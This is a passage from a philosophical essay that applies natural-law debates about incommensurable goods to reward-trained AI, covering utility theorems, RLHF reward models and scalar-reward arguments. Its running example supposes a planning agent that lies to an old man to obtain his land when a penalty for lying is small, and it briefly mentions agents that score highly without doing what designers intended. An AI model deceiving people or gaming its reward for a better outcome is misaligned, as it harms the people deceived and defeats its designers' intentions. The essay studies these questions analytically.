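The designers might raise the penalty for lying to 100, which no building could make up for. But rewards add up over time. If one lie today would save the agent from telling two tomorrow, and the discount factor is 0.9, lying today gives a total of −100 and not lying gives −180, so the agent still does better by lying. Finnis holds that morality absolutely excludes deliberate deception for the sake of results, so his rule forbids today's lie even if it would prevent two others.

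A utilitarian can fairly reply that someone who counts the old man's interests in the total is not treating him merely as a means. This answers the complaint as first worded, but not Finnis's version, which is that the man's interests can be outweighed at all, however much weight they are given.

Designers could instead rule out certain acts before scoring and let the agent maximize over what is left. Finnis argued in 1980 that cost-benefit analysis belongs inside a framework that excludes fraud and certain intentional killings. *Alignment to What* likewise excludes using an innocent person "before any calculation begins". The objection therefore applies to maximizing without limits, and an agent with the right fixed limits would escape it. Such limits are hard to build in practice because developers often have to teach a language model to avoid deception through the same reward that teaches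 it everything else.

### Reward need not be the agent's goal

The complaint about persons assumes that the agent tries to maximize its reward. Roff (2020) assumes this too in *Expected Utilitarianism*, which argues that reinforcement learning produces something akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it brings, except that reward takes the place of pleasure. On this view, the old objections to utilitarianism become safety problems, such as agents that get a high score without doing what their designers wanted.

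Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this misreads what reward does. When an action earns a high reward, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action. This doesn't require the agent to represent reward or aim at it, and Turner thought that trained agents generally would not. Roff quotes a standard textbook's statement that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize its total reward, but that phrase describes the mathematical problem the algorithm works on, not necessarily what the trained agent aims at.

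Turner's point applies to the town's agent, because the reward model was part of its training and need not be running when the agent decides. The agent may have learned to favour health, to copy what similar towns have built, or to write plans that look good to reviewers. The first four steps of the argument describe the reward, so they still hold. The fifth needs rewording, because the agent acts on dispositions that other people's commitments helped to form.

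If the agent is not pursuing a quantity, it cannot be pursuing a meaningless one, so the complaint about measurement applies only to the training signal. The complaint about authority still applies in full, because the annotators' judgments shaped what the agent does. If training distorted those judgments, the town may get a building that reflects nobody's commitments.

Whether the complaint about persons still applies depends on what the agent learned. A small penalty for lying, repeated over thousands of training episodes, might produce an agent that never lies, or one that lies when enough is at stake. Experiments on what models prefer might settle which, but philosophy cannot.

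Some systems do maximize when they make a decision, and Turner's argument doesn't exempt them from the objection. One program may search ahead for the plan with the highest score, while another may draft a dozen plans and deliver the one that a reward model rates highest. If the town's agent worked in either way, with a penalty of 0.4 for lying, the old man would lose his land because the plan that included the lie would still score a tenth of a point higher.

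## Whether a plurality of basic goods makes them incommensurable

The objection to training an agent on one reward starts from the premise that the basic goods have no common scale. New natural lawyers support this premise by arguing that there are several basic goods and that none reduces to another. They also draw from this the stronger conclusion that nobody can rank two options by the goods they offer. Shea notes that classical natural lawyers accept the premise but typically reject the stronger conclusion.

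Items judged on separate criteria can still be ranked. Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, imagines comparing two items for overall competence on two criteria with different scales, where the first counts twice as much as the second. An item that scores 70 and 50 then beats one that scores 60 and 60, by 190 points to 180. If the second criterion counted double instead, the order would reverse, 180 to 170. The ranking depends on a weight that neither scale provides, and natural lawyers of both camps deny that such a weight exists for health and knowledge.

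Goods can be ranked in a fixed order of priority without being given weights. Classical natural lawyers rank them in roughly this way, as when a three of spades beats a nine of diamonds in some card games. Mather points out that such an order has gaps. Even if health outranked both knowledge and beauty, it would not follow that a clinic was better than a building that held both a library and a theatre.

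### The strong claim and the limited claim

In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, Koons calls the new natural lawyers' view "unlimited incomparability" because it applies to every pair of options that serve different kinds of good. Finnis extends the view to options within one good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have an appeal that the other lacks, so he counts them as incommensurable too. Since holidays, music and friendship come in endless kinds, Koons thinks Finnis would have to find incomparable options almost everywhere.

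Koons claims only that some pairs of options are incomparable, a view he finds in Isaiah Berlin. Shea's position is close to this.

Finnis defends the strong claim mainly by arguing that each good can reasonably look like the most important one, so the goods have no order of importance. But particular options might still be comparable even if goods in general have no order. An evening with a friend in trouble might be better than an evening of cards, even if friendship does not outrank play. Koons draws this distinction and complains that many of the new natural lawyers' arguments concern only goods in general.

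People who accept the strong claim do not have to choose at random. Koons lists four ways they can still prefer one option. They may feel more drawn to it, it may fit a commitment they have already made, a moral rule may exclude the alternative, or one good may depend on another, as all future concerts depend on staying alive.

That last possibility weakens Shea's example of the sick person choosing between dinner and the hospital. Someone who dies tonight also loses every later dinner, so a new natural lawyer can recommend the hospital without ranking health above friendship. Some of Shea's other examples avoid this problem. He says reconciling with a former best friend does more for a person than reading the day's news, and finishing the greatest painting of her life does more for an artist than going for a run.

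A new natural lawyer can attribute these judgments to the person's own commitments. Shea replies that people also criticize commitments. He describes a fitness enthusiast who spends all her spare time on diet and exercise and neglects serious knowledge. She need not be wronging anybody, so criticism of her seems to concern how she has ordered the goods.

Finnis can criticize the exercise enthusiast. *John Finnis's Natural Law Theory and a Critique of the Incommensurable* (Wallin, 2012) lists nine requirements of practical reasonableness from Finnis's book, one of which forbids arbitrary preferences among the basic goods. But Finnis also allows a scholar to put knowledge first for forty years. If the enthusiast admits that knowledge is worth having and simply prefers exercise, it is hard to see why her preference is arbitrary and the scholar's is not.

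### Lopsided cases

Chang argues against the idea that differences in kind make things incomparable. She calls something a "notable" example of a value if it is exceptionally fine and a "nominal" one if it is exceptionally poor. Mozart and Michelangelo are notable for creativity. Talentlessi, a very bad painter she has invented, is nominal. Her argument runs:

1. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because the values that make up creativity in music are so different from those in painting.
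2. Talentlessi's paintings have the same kinds of value as Michelangelo's, such as technical skill, but only to a tiny degree.
3. So Mozart and Talentlessi should be incomparable too.
4. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi.
5. So the difference in kind cannot be what makes Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable.

She then imagines a row of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he should be comparable with a painter who is only a little better, because such a small improvement surely could not make comparison impossible. By repeating this step along the row, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

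The argument up to the fifth step seems sound, and one clear case where one basic good far outweighs another would be enough to refute the strong claim. Koons offers several, including the life of an innocent child compared with a trivial amusement. He also points out that Finnis wants people to balance the goods in their lives, which seems to require comparing them. The tenth hour of play in a day is worth much less than the first hour of work, and someone who could not see this would have no reason to stop playing.

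The argument from the row of painters is less convincing. It resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough of them does. Koons accepts comparability only in the lopsided cases. He thinks excellent examples of two different goods are too unlike each other to rank, and poor examples of both are too indistinct. If so, comparability could fade out along the row without ending at any particular painter. Even if Chang is right, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo need be more creative than the other, because she thinks two things can be comparable by being on a par.

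New natural lawyers could also object that Mozart and Talentlessi can be compared by their creativity, while two basic goods might have nothing in common by which to compare them. Shea proposes comparing basic goods by their contribution to a person's flourishing. This is difficult for natural lawyers to reject, since they all say that the basic goods are aspects of flourishing.

### Coffee, golf and the Golden Rule

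The legal philosopher R. George Wright objected that the strong claim would make ordinary moral choices arbitrary. Under that claim, someone enjoying a cup of coffee could have no conclusive moral reason to leave it to save a friend from a painful accidental death, because the coffee and the rescue would serve goods that nobody can rank.

Robert George replied with the case of a golfer who sees a child drowning near the fourteenth hole. The golfer can save her without risk, but he will lose an hour's play. George agrees that he must save her, but bases this on the Golden Rule rather than on life being worth more than golf. The golfer would want somebody to interrupt a game to save him, and this defeats his reason to play on.

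Shea accepts that this answers the charge of arbitrariness, but he thinks George gives the wrong explanation, since the obvious reason to save the child is that her life matters more than the game. He also considers a case where the child is swimming safely and asks the golfer to join her because it would be more fun. The Golden Rule doesn't require him to stop playing, and Shea thinks this is because people applying the rule already judge that a life outweighs a game and that a little extra fun does not.

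Finnis can answer with his view that the Golden Rule relies on a person's feelings about burdens. Koons doubts that the rule can rely on them. He treats feelings as evidence that something is good, so if neither option were better, a stronger feeling for one would not be evidence of anything. A person's feelings can also conflict, since the option that attracts her most now may not be the one she expects to enjoy most or regret least.

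The golfer might be so devoted to the game that he would honestly rather drown than have anyone abandon a round to save him. On Finnis's account, he could then consult his feelings, find the burden of stopping too great, and leave someone to drown. To call those feelings unreasonable, Finnis would seem to need to judge that a life matters more than a round of golf.

### Tollefsen's narrower claim

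A group of philosophers raised more counterexamples to Tollefsen when they discussed one of his papers on a blog for the Romanell fellows. In the University at Buffalo's *Sanctity of Life and Future of Value Arguments* (2024), Stephen Kershnar argues that two doppelgangers whose entire lives are identical must have equally good lives. He adds that two goods together are better than one of them alone, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

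Neither example troubles a new natural lawyer much, because neither sets one kind of good against another, and Finnis already accepts that one option can dominate another. Kershnar's other examples are harder to answer. In one, an archangel forces a lesser angel to choose between letting one person pinch another and letting a third torture, mutilate and kill a fourth. Kershnar says the angel need not flip a coin. In another, a town can have a playground where hundreds of children will play for thousands of hours, or a library from which one person will borrow one book and read the first page.

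David Hershenov, who defends Tollefsen in much of the discussion, is willing to say that even this playground is not the greater good. He says something good would still be lost without the library. That is true, but it doesn't show that losing the library would be as serious as the children's loss.

Tollefsen replies that he means only that a person facing a real choice sees in each option some benefit the other lacks. The doppelgangers are irrelevant because nobody is choosing between them. He allows that an onlooker can rank many things, and says that Bach's Goldberg Variations are a greater work than Charli xcx's album *Brat*. But *Brat* offers a listener something Bach does not, so listening to either can be a reasonable choice. If he had promised his son to listen to *Brat* next, the promise would settle the choice without making *Brat* the greater work.

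Tollefsen applies the same test to a patient who must lose a toe now or a foot later. Losing the foot is worse for health, because it includes losing the toe and more. But refusing the toe operation would satisfy the patient's present wish to avoid it, so the two choices are still incommensurable in Tollefsen's sense.

Understood this way, the claim is very plausible but much weaker than unlimited incomparability. The lesser angel's options pass the test, since allowing the torture would spare somebody a pinch. Tollefsen concludes that neither of two such options has greater goodness, but this follows only if a greater good must include everything in the lesser one. Boyle, Grisez and Finnis made the same assumption in their argument about Jane's second house.

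He also appeals to the regret people feel after choosing, which he thinks believers in commensurability cannot explain. Regret does show that the rejected option had something the chosen one could not replace. But the golfer might regret his unfinished round without doubting that the rescue was better.

### Free choice

Tollefsen's emphasis on the person choosing goes back to the argument from free choice, which Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen set out in *Free Choice* (1976). On this argument, a person chooses freely only when neither option is better, so the options must be incomparable unless they are exactly equal.

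Koons finds several gaps in this argument. It would establish incomparability only where people choose freely, and some defenders of free will think people do this only in a few life-shaping decisions. Also, a person can choose freely if she merely thinks neither option is better, and she may think so because she doesn't know about a real difference between them.

His most interesting reply concerns the decision to stop deliberating. Further thought might always turn up a new consideration, so stopping carries a risk. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine whether the risk is worth taking, because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. A person could therefore face incomparable choices all the time, even if all outcomes were completely ranked.

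### Regan's response

Regan (1986), in *What a Sensible Natural Lawyer and a Sensible Utilitarian Agree about*, accepts more of Finnis's theory than most utilitarians would. He agrees that there is an objective good, of which knowledge is a leading example, and rejects the usual utilitarian view that the good is pleasure or satisfied preference. But he thinks people should maximize the good. He also does not share the worry about free choice, because he follows Kant in thinking that a person acts freely by following the moral law, even when it permits only one act.

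Regan thinks Finnis's list of seven basic goods should have at most two. He denies that life and practical reasonableness are basic, and he groups the other five under broad ideas of knowledge and friendship. He says the problem of commensurability becomes less pressing as the list gets shorter.

Shortening the list helps with some choices. If life is not a basic good, the town can judge the clinic by how much it helps people learn and enjoy one another's company. But the same problem could still arise in a choice between knowledge and friendship. Regan leaves open whether these two can be combined into one good.

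Regan puts more weight on the claim that goods can be commensurable without anything like mechanical measurement. Reasonable people do choose between bundles of different goods, and he sees no reason to doubt that perfectly reasonable people would always choose alike. Actual people disagree, but Finnis himself argues against sceptics that disagreement does not prove there is no answer. This is a fair point, but it only removes an objection to Regan's view. Finnis could reply that perfectly reasonable people would sometimes choose differently because they had adopted different commitments, and Regan gives no argument against this.

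A theorem about voting gives some reason to doubt that a complete ranking exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into one satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Koons treats each good as a voter that ranks options by how much they promote it. Here are invented rankings for the town's three goods.

| Good | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
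| Health | Clinic | Library | Theatre |
| Knowledge | Library | Theatre | Clinic |
| Beauty | Theatre | Clinic | Library |

The clinic beats the library by two votes to one, the library beats the theatre, and the theatre beats the clinic. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and Arrow's theorem implies that every other method violates at least one of his conditions.

One of the theorem's conditions is that only the order of the options counts for each good, not the size of the differences. Koons says a believer in comparability can drop this condition and let a huge gain in health outweigh a slight loss of knowledge. But that requires comparing amounts of different goods, at least roughly, which new natural lawyers say is impossible. Even so, the theorem doesn't support the strong claim, because it rules out only a complete ranking and still allows many particular pairs to be ranked.

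### If there were only one good

Some philosophers hold that all value comes down to one thing, such as pleasure. Chang gives two reasons to doubt that this view rules out incomparable options, though it may seem that its holders would only have to ask which option contained more of that one thing.

The first is that one value can have different qualities. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are both pleasant, but the pleasures are so different that it may be impossible to rank them. The second is that more of a value is not always better, even in terms of that value. Counting works for the number of lives saved, where more is always better, but a person can be too friendly.

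Finnis makes a similar point about a single basic good with his example of two holidays. A council that had resolved to put health first might still have to choose between a maternity ward and a hospice without a common scale for comparing them. So options can be incomparable even when only one basic good is at stake, and the lopsided cases show that options involving several basic goods can sometimes be compared. Training an agent to care about health alone would not by itself give its developer a common scale.

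### What remains of the objection to a single reward

The reconstructed objection assumes only that the basic goods have no common unit, so it isn't refuted by lopsided cases, where one plan is clearly better than another that serves a different good. Those cases do refute the stronger claim that a reward can never correctly rank two plans that serve different goods.

On Koons's limited claim, the difficulty lies in closer choices. The clinic scores 0.3 higher than the library whether or not either building is better. Two plans that any sensible person could rank might differ by the same amount, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases. Where no ranking exists, the order comes entirely from the annotators' commitments, so it matters that nobody in the town authorized them.

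Even a complete ranking of plans would not supply a common scale, because it would not determine which risks are worth taking. Only Regan's view would remove the premise that basic goods are incommensurable. If perfectly reasonable people would agree on every choice between bundles of goods, including risky ones, their choices could supply a common scale. Critics would then have to ask whether paid annotators choose as such people would, which is partly an empirical question.

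Tollefsen's narrower claim supports the objection less than it might seem to, because he lets onlookers rank options, and annotators who compare two building plans are onlookers. His claim applies better to the council, which, when it accepts the clinic, gives up whatever only the library could have offered.

The complaint that a maximizing agent treats persons as quantities may not depend on whether goods are incommensurable. Tollefsen thinks it does, because in his view commensurable goods would make consequentialism inevitable and leave no exceptionless rule against killing. Koons replies that there are other good reasons to reject consequentialism, such as the separateness of persons. Shea also thinks that comparing goods is never enough to settle what is right. If Koons and Shea are correct, it would be wrong for the agent to lie to get the old man's land even if it knew that the better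 site was worth more to the town than the land was to him.

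## The reply that a utility function only represents choices

Finnis assumes that nobody can maximize a quantity without first measuring it. Decision theorists reply that a person who has never measured any good, and who thinks health and knowledge share no unit, can still choose as if she were maximizing a number, because the number only describes her choices. Their reply rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

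### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as "the clinic with a chance of 70 per cent, otherwise an empty site". A library for certain also counts as a lottery, with only one outcome. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four conditions, or axioms, roughly as follows:

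- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if Q ranks between P and R, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between Q and a gamble that gives P with that probability and R otherwise.

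Independence is the least obvious of these. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second gives a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads, as long as it is the same for both coins.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher u, and the u of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The only other functions with both properties are a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, so the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary.

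### A utility function built by hand

Suppose the town council's preferences satisfy the axioms, and it ranks the clinic first, then the library, the theatre and an empty site. To work out its utility function, we can start by assigning 1 to the clinic and 0 to the empty site. Any two numbers would do as long as the clinic's is higher.

Next we offer the council a choice between the library for certain and a gamble that yields the clinic with some probability and an empty site otherwise. The council takes the gamble if the probability is 0.99 and the library if it is 0.1. By continuity, the council is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 0.7, the library scores 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives the theatre a score of 0.5.

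These scores determine choices the council has not yet faced. Suppose a coin toss decides between the library and the theatre. By independence, we can replace the library with a 0.7 chance of the clinic, which the council likes equally, and the theatre with a 0.5 chance. The council therefore likes the coin toss as much as a 0.6 chance of the clinic, so if a contractor offers a 0.65 chance instead, the council will accept. Every lottery over these buildings can be reduced in this way to some chance of getting the clinic, and on this scale that chance is the lottery's utility.

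The second scale below multiplies every score by 50 and adds 20.

| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Empty site | 0 | 20 |
| Theatre | 0.5 | 45 |
| Coin toss between library and theatre | 0.6 | 50 |
| 0.65 chance of the clinic, otherwise an empty site | 0.65 | 52.5 |
| Library | 0.7 | 55 |
| Clinic | 1 | 70 |

The order is the same on both scales, so the council makes the same choices. But the clinic scores 43 per cent more than the library on the first scale and 27 per cent more on the second, so neither percentage means anything. The ratio between gaps is the same on both scales, with the step from the empty site to the library two and a third times the step from the library to the clinic. Utility is therefore like temperature in Fahrenheit, where ratios between differences are meaningful but ratios between readings are not.

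That ratio reflects only which gambles the council would take, not how much health the clinic would bring or how much knowledge the library would. A council that hated risk might refuse any gamble with less than a 0.7 chance of success, even if it thought the clinic several times more useful than the library.

### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" encourages people to misread these numbers. Bentham used it for an object's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure. Economists later used it for the benefit itself, and later still for a number that represents preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome urges philosophers to stop using "utility" to mean a person's good. He thinks economists should never have invented that use, because "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit" already have that meaning and the extra word leads to mistakes.

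It would be a mistake to conclude from the score of 0.7 that the library contains 70 per cent as much good as the clinic. Economists can make this mistake when they recommend a policy, and so can critics who complain that any utility function treats goods as commensurable. Calling the council a utility maximizer, in the theorem's sense, means only that its preferences meet the theorem's four conditions.

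So the reply succeeds against one use of Finnis's argument. His comparison with the page, the number and the book is an objection to adding up goods, which the council did not do. His own account of commitments also helps the decision theorist, because a scholar whose commitments consistently settled every choice she could face, including gambles, would have a utility function even if the goods were incommensurable.

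But Finnis was attacking the instruction to produce the greatest net good, which is meant to tell people what they ought to do. In the theorem's sense, a consistent person maximizes her utility by doing what she already prefers. Someone who wants above all to keep other people ignorant can satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem gives no reason to call the council's ranking better than his. A consequentialist who wants to use the theorem has to apply the axioms to "better than" instead of "preferred to", and then show that betterness satisfies them.

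### What the axioms take for granted

This is hard to show, because completeness would rule out incomparable goods. Suppose the council is asked for its break-even point and says it would take the gamble at 0.95 and the library at 0.3, but has no view in between. The construction then cannot continue, because the library has no single score.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference, such as judging that you would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, from lacking a judgment about which you prefer. A common test is to improve one option slightly and see whether the person now prefers it. They mention justice and mercy as virtues that some philosophers think are incomparable, and note that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

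Completeness, as von Neumann and Morgenstern use it, is a condition on an agent's preferences, whereas Finnis's claim is about the goods. The council could complete its preferences by resolving to put health first, but the goods would still be incomparable. Incomparable goods therefore do not prevent anyone from having a utility function, though they do mean that a council without one need not have overlooked anything.

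Classical natural lawyers might object to continuity instead. If a higher good always takes priority over a lower one, there may be no break-even point between them. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that dropping continuity while keeping the other three axioms turns utility into an ordered list of numbers, a result Melvin Hausner published in 1954. The agent compares the first entries and looks at the second only if the first are equal.

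### Adding up the residents

A utility function for one agent does not measure the good of everyone, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi tried to connect the two. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that the preferences of a society, or of someone judging on its behalf, satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. He proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' functions. This looks much like utilitarianism, and Harsanyi thought it supported that view.

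His theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose Ana gives the clinic 1 and the library 0.4, while Ben gives the clinic 0.5 and the library 1, and both give an empty site 0. With equal weights, the clinic wins by 1.5 to 1.4. But doubling Ben's numbers represents his preferences equally well, and then the library wins by 2.4 to 2. As with the two books, the winner depends on the units. To fix the scales, somebody has to judge how much Ben's wishes count against Ana's, which can't be determined from either person's choices between gambles.

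Amartya Sen raised a further objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark later developed. The utility numbers represent preferences between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to treat them as amounts of welfare. Suppose we could measure each resident's good directly, and each resident dislikes risk, with a utility equal to the square root of her good. One plan gives one resident 100 and another 0. A second plan gives them 36 each. The first plan contains more good, 100 against 72, but the second has the higher total utility, 12 against 10, so a council that adds up utilities would choose the plan with less good.

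Harsanyi can answer that preferences under risk are the best measure of good there is, but that needs a separate argument, since his theorem holds whether or not they are. *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome 1987) examines how far the theorem can support the claim that general good is the sum of individuals' good. In another paper, Broome calls Harsanyi's view of how strongly the theorem supports utilitarianism "perhaps, an overstatement", though he values the link it makes between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality. Finnis can go further than Sen, whose objection leaves open that welfare is a quantity that utility fails to track.

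Reward models face the same problem, because developers fit one model to many annotators who disagree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes this fitting as aggregation. It also reports that even after optimal training, a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can score answer B above answer A when every annotator prefers A. Such a model fails to reflect even a unanimous preference, so its scores do not add up everyone's good.

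### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar debate. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, suggesting that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. They accepted that agents have several objectives, but thought a scalar reward could represent weighted combinations of them.

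Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss some reasonable choices. In an invented example, a clinic scores 10 for health and 0 for knowledge, a library scores 0 and 10, and a small building with a surgery and a reading room scores 4 and 4. No option scores higher than another on both. If the weights add up to one, at least one of them is a half or more, so either the clinic or the library always gets at least 5, while the shared building always gets 4. No choice of weights would select the shared building, though a council might well want it.

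This is an argument against weighted sums more than against single numbers. A designer could score each plan by the *lower* of its two marks, and the shared building would win. But this method has a problem when rewards add up over time. If the town builds the clinic this year and the library next year, each year's lower mark is 0, so the total is 0, although the town ends up with 10 for each good.

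Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that a scalar reward cannot express. They studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current state and action, not on what came before. One of their cases has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state.

In the town version of the same case, the agent must fill a north site and then a south site, and the council wants one clinic and one library, in either order. A Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each building on each site. Adding the totals for the two mixed plans, clinic then library and library then clinic, uses each number once, and so does adding the totals for two clinics and two libraries. The two sums are therefore equal, so the mixed plans cannot both score higher than both of the other plans. Discounting the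 second building doesn't change this, because it shrinks the same numbers in both sums.

Such cases are common in very small worlds. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random tasks for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient method for finding a reward where one exists. But the result has little to do with the plurality of goods, since the council's problem disappears once the agent's description of the south site includes what already stands on the north site.

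Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. If "goals and purposes" means preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward also requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, under which putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. An earlier event can therefore weaken or cancel a later preference, but never reverse it. The council breaks this axiom because it prefers a library in the south after a clinic in the north, but a clinic in the south after a library in the north.

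These conditions bear on Finnis's claim mainly through completeness. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that designers who accept the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable options. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in one unit. They are right that a reward cannot represent options that the agent cannot rank. But they claim too much about incommensurability, because the council's utility function gave the clinic and the library scores without measuring either in a common unit of good.

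*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that completeness fails for evolved organisms. It gives two reasons: no fact makes grass better than grasshoppers, and living things seek only to do well enough to persist, which no scalar reward can represent. Both reasons seem weak. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if no fact made grass better than grasshoppers. And a scalar reward can represent the aim of doing well enough by assigning 1 to outcomes that meet that standard and 0 to the rest.

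These theorems can show a designer what she has assumed by writing down one reward, but they cannot establish that the town's goals are incomplete, because that depends on health, knowledge and the council.

### Rules that no penalty can express

Continuity matters for agents that must never do certain things. The agent that wanted the old man's land could gain 0.5 by lying to him. Suppose the designers set the penalty for a lie at 100, and the agent finds a plan that gets the better site with a 0.4 per cent chance of having to lie. The expected penalty is 0.4, which is less than the gain of 0.5, so the agent accepts the plan. A larger penalty only lowers the chance of lying that the agent will accept.

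Shakerinava and colleagues propose an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any lottery with a chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe lottery. Such preferences violate continuity, so no scalar utility can represent them. Two numbers can represent them if the agent compares the probability of staying safe first and uses the ordinary reward to break ties. They show that the best policies for such an agent keep many of the convenient properties of policies trained on one reward.

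This comes closer to Finnis's rule against deception than a penalty does, but it isn't the same rule. All unsafe outcomes are equally bad under the axiom. If lies count as unsafe, the agent would be indifferent between lying today and taking a course on which it is certain to lie tomorrow, whereas Finnis forbids today's lie whatever will happen tomorrow. The axiom also creates a practical problem, because almost any plan carries some slight chance of a false statement. The agent would make nearly every decision by comparing those chances, and would seldom consider which building the town needs.

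### When the number comes first

The decision theorist's reply depends on the preferences coming before the numbers. The council had preferences, including preferences between gambles, and the numbers described them afterwards. If the council changed its mind, the numbers would have to change too. Training reverses this order, because the reward exists before the agent has any disposition to choose between clinics and libraries, and training uses the reward to produce that disposition.

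*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) is the newest statement of the representation view. Abel and Ho hold that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets its meaning from the preference between policies that it refers to. They say that starting from rewards has arguably been the standard implicit approach in reinforcement learning since the field began, because rewards are easy to compute with. They leave open whether researchers should start from preferences instead.

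In one of their examples, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours rewards herself each day she improves on the previous day's time. If she attaches no penalty to getting slower, she collects the most rewards by improving, falling back and improving again, for ever. Her rewards therefore represent a preference she never had.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preferences do come first, because annotators compare answers before anyone fits a reward model. But the annotators supply much less than the theorem needs. Nobody asks them what chance of getting the clinic they would consider as good as getting the library for certain, and how often they pick one over the other doesn't determine what risks they would take.

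The town can see the difference in how likely the clinic must be to succeed before the agent chooses it over the library. For the council, that threshold is 70 per cent. For an agent that maximizes the reward model's scores, with 7.2 for the clinic, 6.9 for the library and 0 for an empty site, it is about 96 per cent. But the formula for paired comparisons uses only the gaps between scores, so the model would fit the annotators' choices equally well if both its scores were 6 lower. The scores would then be 1.2 and 0.9, and with the empty site still at 0, the agent would switch at 75 per cent. If the reward model had scored the empty site too, subtracting 6 from every score would not change the threshold, but the gaps between scores would still come from the annotators' rates of agreement.

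*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in theory gives designers "license" to build reward functions, but it also lists reasons for caution. For example, people's preferences drift, and the visual layout of the choices affects which one they pick. The theorem applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms, and designers seldom check whether the annotators' preferences do. Some preferences can't satisfy them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that no scalar reward can fit a cycle of comparisons, such as the one that majority voting produced among the town's three buildings.

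Once a reward model exists, though, completeness and transitivity hold automatically. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem, defines a learned reward model so that it comes with a preference relation.

Finnis remarks that adopting a system of weights is nothing like computing with it. The council adopted a weight when it settled on 0.7, and any later arithmetic worked out the consequences. In training, the arithmetic uses weights produced by a fitting procedure, possibly without anyone having considered whether to adopt them. The reply that a utility function only represents choices is correct about the council, but for many pairs of plans the reward may not represent anyone's choices.

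The council could restore the original order by stating its own break-even points and having the developers build the reward from them. That would work for every pair of plans on which the council has a settled view. For other pairs, the council would have to invent a number, or the agent would need some way to leave the two plans unranked.

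## Small improvements and options that cannot be ranked

Improving one option slightly is a test that distinguishes being indifferent between two options from lacking a preference between them. Joseph Raz used the same test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to see whether the options themselves are equally good.

Suppose the council has studied both plans and thinks neither building is better than the other. The architect then offers to add a reading garden to the library at no extra cost. Every councillor prefers the library with the garden to the library without it, but none thinks the garden makes it better than the clinic. If the clinic and the plain library had been equally good, any improvement to the library would have made it better than the clinic. The garden did not, so the two buildings were not equally good.

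Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses it to discuss hard comparisons, such as between careers in accounting and skydiving. The preferences it describes conflict with two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms taken together. Let C be the clinic, L the plain library and L+ the library with the garden.

1. The council does not prefer C to L or L to C.
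2. By completeness, it is indifferent between C and L.
3. It prefers L+ to L.
4. It does not prefer L+ to C.
5. By completeness and line 4, it likes C at least as much as L+.
6. By line 2, it likes L at least as much as C.
7. By transitivity and lines 5 and 6, it likes L at least as much as L+.
8. Line 7 contradicts line 3.

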